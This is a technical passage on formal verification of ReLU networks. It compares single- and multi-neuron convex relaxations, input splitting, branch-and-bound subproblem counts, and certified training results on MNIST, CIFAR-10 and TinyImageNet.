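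This step does not need the full strength of P₁. A joint hull of two neurons is enough, because the two pre-activations always differ by n − m and kPoly's inequalities can express that relation. Relaxing the two neurons separately with triangles does not always give exact bounds. For example, for ρ(x) − ρ(x) on [−1, 1], m and n are both 0, and the triangle relaxation gives t in [−½, ½]. The clip is then ρ(t) − ρ(t), which is exactly 0, but the triangle relaxation gives [−¼, ¼].

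Every CPWL function has a ReLU network that computes it, and the clip can be added to the end of any network. Mao and colleagues conclude that for every CPWL function f and every polytope X, there is a network that agrees with f on X and for which P₁ is exact on X. Outside X, the new network may differ from f, because its output always stays within [m, n].

This proves that a suitable network exists but gives no way to verify f, because the construction uses the exact bounds m and n, which the verifier is supposed to find. Mao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the construction is not practical. Guessing the bounds doesn't help either. If a verifier clips the output at β to prove that f is at most β, the clipped network meets that bound whether or not f does. To apply the result to f, the verifier would have to show that clipping never changes the output on X, which is the original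 problem.

### Copying the input does not work

The ICLR poster by Mao and colleagues sketches a different construction, which an earlier version of the paper also used. It adds neurons to every hidden layer that carry the input x forward unchanged. The last hidden layer then contains both x and the values computed from it, so according to the proof, P₁ must obtain the convex hull of the network's whole graph.

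That conclusion does not follow, because P₁ builds its last hull from the values that the earlier constraints allow, and these include values the network never produces. A counterexample is the network ρ(x) − ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) on [−1, 1], whose output is always 0. Its first ReLU layer outputs (0, 2) at x = −1 and (1, 0) at x = 1. With the input copied alongside, the average of these two runs is (½, 1) with a copied input of 0. Since 0 is a valid input, the copy does not exclude this point. The later layers map it to ½, so P₁ still returns [0, ½].

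The theorem itself survives, because the clip proves it by other means.

### Interval arithmetic is exact after a clip too

Mao and colleagues present this result as a difference between multi-neuron and single-neuron relaxations. They write in their abstract that such rewriting cannot make single-neuron methods complete. The calculation below, which is not from their paper, tests that claim with IBP, the loosest of the common relaxations.

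Instead of placing the two new ReLUs side by side, apply them in sequence:

s = n − ρ(n − t), then g = m + ρ(s − m).

The first step caps t at n and the second raises anything below m to m, so g again equals f on X. Suppose IBP has computed the interval [ℓ, u] for t. The bounds are sound, so ℓ ≤ m and u ≥ n. IBP then proceeds as follows:

| Quantity | Interval from IBP | For y + ρ(x − y) on the unit square |
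|---|---|---|
| t | [ℓ, u] | [0, 2] |
| ρ(n − t) | [0, n − ℓ] | [0, 1] |
| s | [ℓ, n] | [0, 1] |
| ρ(s − m) | [0, n − m] | [0, 1] |
| g | [m, n] | [0, 1] |

The result is exact for every network and every input polytope. If X is not a box, IBP starts from the smallest box containing it, and the calculation is the same. The triangle relaxation and DeepPoly with slope 0 are never looser than IBP on the same network, so they are also exact.

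IBP needs the two ReLUs in sequence, as in the ramps that Baader and colleagues use for monotone functions. With the side-by-side clip, it returns [−1, 2] for the maximum, which is worse than using no clip.

Rewriting a network does not separate P₁ from single-neuron methods if the bounds only need to be exact on one fixed input set, because every CPWL function can be written as a network for which IBP is exact on that set. Mao and colleagues contrast their result with the impossibility result for the maximum, but the contrast arises because their result concerns one polytope fixed in advance, while the impossibility result concerns exactness on all boxes. A clipped network can lose its exact bounds on a smaller box, like the capped network for the maximum discussed earlier.

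### What remains when the bounds must hold on all boxes

The running example separates P₁ from the triangle relaxation under the stricter standard. No network for the maximum of two inputs has exact triangle bounds on every box. P₁, however, is exact on every box for y + ρ(x − y), because this network has only one hidden layer. The first affine layer causes no error, P₁ takes the exact hull of the ReLU layer, and the output is linear in that layer's values.

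By the same reasoning, P₁ is exact on every polytope for every ReLU network with one hidden layer. Such networks can compute every CPWL function of one input, which gives the positive all-boxes theorem of Baader and colleagues. They cannot compute every CPWL function of two inputs. For example, they cannot compute max(0, x, y), because it bends along three half-lines that meet at the origin, whereas each neuron in a single hidden layer bends the function along an entire line.

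A second layer gives exact bounds for this function. The network can first compute max(x, y), whose range P₁ finds exactly, and then apply one more ReLU. Since that ReLU is a non-decreasing function of a single number, the final range is exact on every box.

No theorem appears to settle whether every CPWL function of two or more inputs has a network that P₁ bounds exactly on all boxes. The clip cannot provide such a network, because m and n change from box to box.

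### Splitting the input into polytopes

The second route keeps the network and divides the input set. It relies on the condition from the previous section, that P₁ is exact when the network maps the input set to a convex polytope at every layer. Mao and colleagues describe the procedure in outline:

1. Start with X as the only part.
2. For each layer in turn, compute the set of values that each part produces.
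3. Where this set is not a convex polytope, divide the part into as few pieces as possible whose images are convex polytopes.
4. After the last layer, run P₁ on each part, and take the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound.

The procedure always ends. In the worst case, it divides X until no neuron switches within a part. The network is affine on such a part, and affine maps send convex polytopes to convex polytopes.

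The bent-path network needs only one split, at x = 0, where the path bends. The path is straight on [−1, 0] and on [0, 1], so neither half's hull contains the false point (1, ½). P₁ returns [T, 3T] on both halves. A neuron in the next layer still switches at x = ½, but this doesn't loosen the bounds because only an affine layer follows it. Mao and colleagues' proposition allows for this by requiring convex images only after the affine layers.

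They also call the condition necessary, but this is true only in a limited sense. If some image is not convex, P₁ fails for some choice of later layers, though not necessarily for the network's actual ones. For example, suppose the bent path (ρ(x + 1), ρ(x)) feeds another ReLU layer that leaves both numbers unchanged, and the network then adds them. The output ranges over [0, 3], and P₁ computes this range without any cut.

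Computing the images and dividing them into convex pieces may take a lot of computation, and Mao and colleagues leave a practical algorithm to future work. Choosing good cuts is hard even for simpler relaxations. In *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021) study the triangle relaxation with a divided input set. For a network with one hidden layer, cutting the input wherever a neuron switches on or off eliminates the relaxation error. This can produce too many parts, so they also consider dividing the input into just two. They prove that finding the two-part split with the smallest actual error is NP-hard, so their method minimises a worst-case estimate given by a formula.

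The resulting cut is generally not parallel to an axis, and the maximum of two inputs shows why that freedom is useful. One cut along x = y makes the triangle relaxation of y + ρ(x − y) exact on both sides. Cuts parallel to the axes never achieve this, however many there are. Some box [p, 1] × [q, 1] always remains at the top right corner, with p and q below 1, and its upper bound is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(2 − p − q),

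which is greater than 1. On a grid of k × k equal squares, the overall bound is 1 + 1/(2k) with the triangle and 1 + 1/k with IBP. Mao and colleagues give the IBP case as an example of a method that would need infinitely many parts.

### Counting subproblems

Mao and colleagues compare methods by the number of subproblems each needs, in the worst case, to obtain exact bounds. They compare this number with the number of activation patterns, the on/off patterns that occur on X. They state that branch and bound needs at most that many subproblems with a multi-neuron relaxation, and at least that many with a single-neuron relaxation.

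The first half holds because the network is affine once the activation pattern is fixed, so a relaxation that keeps the affine equations and the split conditions is exact. The second half depends on the proof's stopping rule. A single-neuron subproblem counts as finished only when it has no unstable neurons left, since exactness is guaranteed only then, but the proof allows the multi-neuron method to stop earlier.

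This rule often makes the verifier continue after it has the exact answer. For example, the triangle relaxation is exact for ρ(x) + ρ(−x) on [−1, 1], although both neurons are unstable. A verifier can confirm this with little computation by running the network on the inputs where the linear program reached its bounds. Here the upper bound of 1 occurs at x = 1 and the lower bound of 0 at x = 0, and the network outputs exactly these values there.

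The next table counts the subproblems for both methods, each of which stops as soon as its bounds are exact. The entries are calculations for small networks, not results from the paper. The pattern counts exclude inputs at which a pre-activation is zero.

| Network | Activation patterns | Triangle | P₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ(x) + ρ(−x) on [−1, 1] | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ρ(x) − ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) on [−1, 1] | 2 | 2 | 2 |
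| Bent path with f, on [−1, 1] | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| y + ρ(x − y) on the unit square | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the first and third rows, the triangle relaxation needs fewer subproblems than there are patterns, so the second half of the statement fails without the special stopping rule. The weaker claim that P₁ never needs more parts than the triangle relaxation still holds. P₁ is at least as tight on every part, so any division of the input that makes the triangle relaxation exact also makes P₁ exact.

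Multi-neuron relaxations do not always need fewer subproblems. The paper's introduction says they need strictly fewer, and the poster extends this to every certification problem, but the proposition proves only that they need no more than single-neuron relaxations. The counts are equal in the second row of the table. They are also equal for any network without unstable neurons, since both methods then need one subproblem. The poster also notes that fewer subproblems do not directly imply a shorter running time, since each multi-neuron subproblem may take longer.

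### The maximum of d inputs

Mao and colleagues' main example of a large difference is the maximum of d numbers between 0 and 1, computed by a chain of two-input maxima:

r₁ = x₁, rᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ₊₁ + ρ(rᵢ − xᵢ₊₁).

The network returns the last of these values, r_d, and has d − 1 unstable neurons. Each running maximum can be above or below the next input regardless of the earlier comparisons, so all 2^(d−1) activation patterns occur.

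P₁ needs no splitting. Each running maximum depends only on inputs the chain has already used, so it varies independently of the next input. Every step is a two-input maximum on a box, which P₁ bounds exactly. Even the weaker relaxation M₁ is enough. Mao and colleagues note that the number of constraints grows only linearly with d.

For the single-neuron case, splitting starts with the first neuron and gives two subproblems. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then r₂ = x₁, which leaves the maximum of x₁, x₃, …, x_d to bound. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the maximum of x₂, x₃, …, x_d is left. Each is the maximum of d − 1 inputs, which the triangle relaxation cannot bound exactly on this network. The number of subproblems doubles with each further input and reaches 2^(d−1).

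Starting from the other end of the chain gives a very different count. Split the last neuron, whose pre-activation is r_{d−1} − x_d:

- If r_{d−1} ≤ x_d, the output is x_d. Its bounds of 0 and 1 are exact, and the verifier can stop, even though the earlier neurons are still unstable.
- If r_{d−1} ≥ x_d, the output is r_{d−1}, the maximum of the first d − 1 inputs, and the verifier splits the neuron before it.

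Each split now finishes one subproblem and leaves one open, so the total is d.

| Inputs | Splitting the first neuron first, or waiting until all neurons are stable | Splitting the last neuron first, stopping when exact | P₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 512 | 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 20 | 1 |

The poster claims that multi-neuron relaxations have an exponential advantage in running time on this function. This is true when they are compared with a verifier that works through the chain from the front or continues until no neuron is unstable. Compared with a verifier that starts at the back and stops when its bounds are exact, P₁ reduces the number of subproblems from at most d to one. Both methods then run in polynomial time, since each subproblem is a linear program of modest size.

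If a branching rule tries several splits before choosing one, there is some reason to try the last neurons first. With three inputs, the triangle relaxation's upper bound is 1.9 before any split. Splitting the first neuron lowers it to 1.5 in both subproblems, while splitting the last neuron lowers it to 1.5 in one and to the exact value, 1, in the other.

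## Whether tighter relaxations help in training

Clipping, the rewriting in the previous section, changes a network by hand and needs its exact bounds in advance. Certified training instead uses gradient descent to look for weights that give tight bounds. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network classifies a training image. If sᵢ is the score of class i and t is the correct class, the usual loss is

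ln(1 + Σ_{i≠t} exp(sᵢ − s_t)).

Certified training replaces each difference sᵢ − s_t with an upper bound that a relaxation computes over all allowed changes to the image. Adversarial training uses the differences at one changed image, found by an attack such as PGD, so it may underestimate the worst case.

After training, a verifier measures certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly under every allowed change. Standard accuracy is the share it classifies correctly without any change. Training with tighter bounds has often produced worse networks. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small convolutional MNIST network with five relaxations at ε = 0.3. They based their measure of tightness on how many images each relaxation certifies on a normally trained network over a range of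 radii.

| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (IBP's bounds for unstable neurons, backward substitution for the rest) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (IBP for hidden intervals, CROWN for the output) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| DeepPoly/CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

IBP came first in five of their six combinations of dataset and network. In the sixth, CROWN-IBP beat it by 0.7 percentage points.

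### Jumps and bends in the loss

Good weights exist for the tighter relaxations too. For example, hBox is never looser than IBP, so it would certify at least 86.8% of the images on the IBP-trained network, but training with hBox led to worse weights. Jovanović and colleagues attribute such failures to two properties of the loss.

The first is discontinuity. Take the network ρ(x + w) + 1 with x in [−1, 1] and a single weight w. Its true minimum is 1 for every w between −1 and 1, and IBP computes this exactly. DeepPoly uses slope 0 when w ≤ 0, which also gives 1, but it switches to slope 1 when w > 0, and its lower bound drops to w. If training is used to raise this bound from w = 0.1, the gradient points towards larger w, although lowering w to 0 would raise the bound to 1. CROWN-IBP and hBox also have such jumps, but IBP and DeepZ do not.

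The second property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bounds become as functions of the first layer's weights. IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in a change δ to these weights. DeepZ and CROWN divide by u − l at every unstable neuron, so their bounds are ratios of polynomials in δ. The degree of these polynomials can multiply from layer to layer, and with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the paper's formula allows a degree of up to 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

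The five relaxations differ in too many ways for the table to test this explanation. A more direct experiment used deliberately loosened versions of IBP. Widening every pre-activation interval by 1 on each side gave a certified accuracy of 80.0%. A second version was tighter, with a widening that varied between 0 and 1 and jumped as the bounds changed. Its certified accuracy was 81.8% when the jumps were rare and 57.0% when they were a thousand times as frequent. More frequent jumps also make the loss steeper between them, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of discontinuity. Jovanović and colleagues also modified the existing relaxations systematically, but repairing one property often damaged another, and no variant beat IBP.

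### How IBP training constrains the weights

IBP is very loose on ordinary networks, so IBP training has to produce unusual ones. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) analyses this for networks without ReLUs. For weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and an input box with half-width ε in every coordinate, the true output ranges have half-widths equal to ε times the row sums of |W₂W₁|. IBP uses |W₂||W₁| instead. The two agree only if, for each input and output, all the paths through the hidden neurons have the same sign, because paths of opposite sign cancel in |W₂W₁| but not in |W₂||W₁|.

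If no weight is zero, this condition lets only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in a d × d matrix W₂W₁ be chosen freely, or 19 of 100 for d = 10. A network that meets it cannot even compute the pair of outputs x + y and x − y. In experiments with ReLU networks, IBP training brought the ratio of the optimal interval widths to the IBP widths close to 1, whereas training without IBP barely raised it.

These constraints reduce accuracy. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) retrained the main methods with the same code and careful tuning. On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy was 91.3% with ordinary training and 48.5% with IBP training at ε = 8/255.

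Newer methods therefore use IBP more sparingly. SABR applies it to a smaller box around an image found by an attack, and MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss. These losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, but the certificates are still sound because a complete verifier checks the trained network. In the CTBENCH experiments at small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest IBP bounds. At larger radii the relation was less clear.

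### What the expressivity theorems imply for training

The theorems on functions of one input give a reason to keep trying tighter relaxations, because for convex functions the triangle relaxation is exact on far more networks than DeepPoly with a fixed slope. Baader and colleagues hypothesise that training would also have this larger set of networks to choose from, which could yield better networks with the same architecture if gradient descent could find them.

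The theorems do not prove that tighter relaxations help in training. They concern exact bounds on every box, while a classifier only needs a provably positive margin on the boxes around its images. For a fixed architecture, the best achievable certified accuracy is at least as high under a tighter relaxation as under a looser one, but this follows from the tighter bounds, without the theorems. It is a conjecture that the best accuracy is noticeably higher on real images, or that a suitable network is easier to find when more of them exist.

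The approximation theorem for IBP guarantees that, with enough neurons, some network has IBP bounds as close to exact as desired, so any advantage of a tighter relaxation has to come from smaller networks or an easier search. The impossibility result for the maximum of two inputs does not limit certified accuracy, since the error it guarantees may be tiny. Baader and colleagues take it as a reason to study multi-neuron methods, but it doesn't show that those methods would train better networks.

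### Smoothing the loss

If jumps in the loss are the obstacle, averaging over nearby weights should help. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss L at weights θ with

L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + e)],

where every entry of e is an independent normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They prove that L_σ is continuous and infinitely differentiable unless L grows extremely fast. In the example with ρ(x + w) + 1, the jump at w = 0 becomes a slope that gradient descent can follow. If σ is too small, the jumps hardly change, and if it is too large, the useful minima disappear as well.

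Finding the average exactly would take too much computation, so PGPE and RGS estimate it. PGPE evaluates the loss at pairs of weights θ + e and θ − e and moves θ according to the differences, without needing the gradient of the bounds. RGS averages ordinary gradients at two randomly changed copies of the weights. It is up to 40 times faster than PGPE, but the gradients on either side of a jump in the loss contain no information about the jump.

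The first experiments used networks with 5,000 to 7,000 weights. The table shows certified accuracy, measured with MN-BaB whatever the relaxation used in training.

| Dataset and ε | IBP, ordinary gradients | DeepPoly, ordinary gradients | IBP, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
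| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

With PGPE, DeepPoly did better than IBP in all four settings. But at the two larger radii, IBP with ordinary gradients was still the best of the four methods. Unlike the other runs, the PGPE runs started from adversarially trained networks, so only the comparison between the two PGPE columns isolates the effect of the relaxation.

Balauca and colleagues also trained an MNIST network with 1,100 weights using α-CROWN, limited to one step of slope optimisation. Its certified accuracy was 85.15%, compared with 85.00% for DeepPoly with PGPE and 82.46% for ordinary IBP training. The difference between α-CROWN and DeepPoly is 15 images out of 10,000, which is too small to show that the extra tightness helped.

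RGS made it possible to train larger networks. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, a network with 281,000 weights reached a certified accuracy of 45.4% with IBP, 53.2% with DeepPoly, 53.8% with MTL-IBP and 54.9% with DeepPoly and RGS. Most of the improvement over IBP therefore came without smoothing, and the paradox did not occur on this network. On a wider network with 1.25 million weights, DeepPoly with RGS reached a certified accuracy of 59.3%, compared with 56.4% for MTL-IBP, and also had the higher standard accuracy.

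The advantage disappeared at ε = 8/255, where DeepPoly with RGS reached 25.3% and IBP reached 29.1%. Starting from the IBP-trained network raised the DeepPoly result to 29.3%, still slightly below MTL-IBP's 29.6%. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii require stronger constraints on the weights than DeepPoly imposes.

Training with tighter relaxations also takes far longer. For the 281,000-weight network, DeepPoly with RGS used 2.2 GPU-hours for each of 160 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, or about 350 GPU-hours in total. IBP took one hour on a single GPU, and MTL-IBP took about three. Balauca and colleagues did not have enough compute to use DeepPoly on the seven-layer network that has achieved the best results for ReLU networks, which has 17 million weights on CIFAR-10.

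### Current accuracies

Two papers improved those results by training a student network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher, which is accurate and hard to attack but almost impossible to verify. CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), penalises differences between the two networks' values just before the final layer. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), trains the student to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original image. Both methods still use IBP for the certified part of the loss.

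The table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent, for seven-layer networks. The first three columns of results come from the CTBENCH experiments. The TinyImageNet figures are low because the dataset has 200 classes.

| Dataset and ε | IBP | CROWN-IBP | MTL-IBP | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.9 / 98.3 | 98.9 / 98.2 | 99.2 / 98.4 | – | 99.3 / 98.5 |
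| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.5 / 93.8 | 98.5 / 93.9 | 98.7 / 93.9 | – | 98.9 / 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 67.6 / 57.1 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 81.6 / 64.4 | 79.2 / 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 55.2 / 35.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.8 / 19.8 | 28.4 / 22.1 | 36.0 / 27.7 | 43.9 / 27.6 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

CROWN-IBP, the only method here that uses tighter bounds than IBP, certified more images than IBP on TinyImageNet and on CIFAR-10 at the small radius, but fewer on CIFAR-10 at the large radius. This matches the smoothing experiments. Mixing in adversarial training helped much more than the tighter bounds did.

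Small differences between the last three columns mean little because the three groups used different verifiers. Melis and colleagues also compared the two distillation methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, using the same teacher and code for both. AD-CERT certified 65.2% and CC-Dist 59.8%. They used settings chosen for AD-CERT, which may explain why CC-Dist did worse than in De Palma's experiments.

At ε = 8/255, a tighter relaxation could add little when verifying the trained networks. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was 35.4%, and attacks put the upper limit at 36.0%. Better results at this radius therefore require a different network. SortNet, a non-ReLU network designed to limit how fast its outputs can change, reaches 40.4%.

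Tuning also affects how large the progress looks. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched 300 configurations per method on each benchmark and compared the best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all contributed to the best trade-offs, so plain IBP was still competitive there. At the small radii, SABR and MTL-IBP were clearly ahead. They also found that the common practice of tuning on the test set inflates results. On CIFAR-10, choosing the settings on separate validation images always gave worse trade-offs.

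### Training with several neurons at once

No published work appears to have trained a network with a multi-neuron relaxation. MN-BaB's joint constraints helped verify many of the networks above, but they were applied only after training. In their paper on multi-neuron expressiveness, Mao and colleagues suggest designing training methods for such relaxations as future work. Jovanović and colleagues excluded multi-neuron relaxations from their study because they require too much computation, so the continuity and sensitivity of these relaxations are also unknown.

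Balauca and colleagues point out that PGPE could use multi-neuron constraints because it needs no gradients, though perhaps only for small networks. PRIMA's running times give a rough idea of how long this would take. PRIMA took 159 seconds per image on the 5x100 network, so bounding each of MNIST's 60,000 training images once would take 110 days on one machine. PGPE evaluated 256 versions of the weights for every update, so one pass through the training set would take 77 years. A training method could omit PRIMA's mixed-integer step and use far fewer constraints, but even α-CROWN, a single-neuron method, took almost 6 GPU-hours per pass on the network with 1,100 weights.
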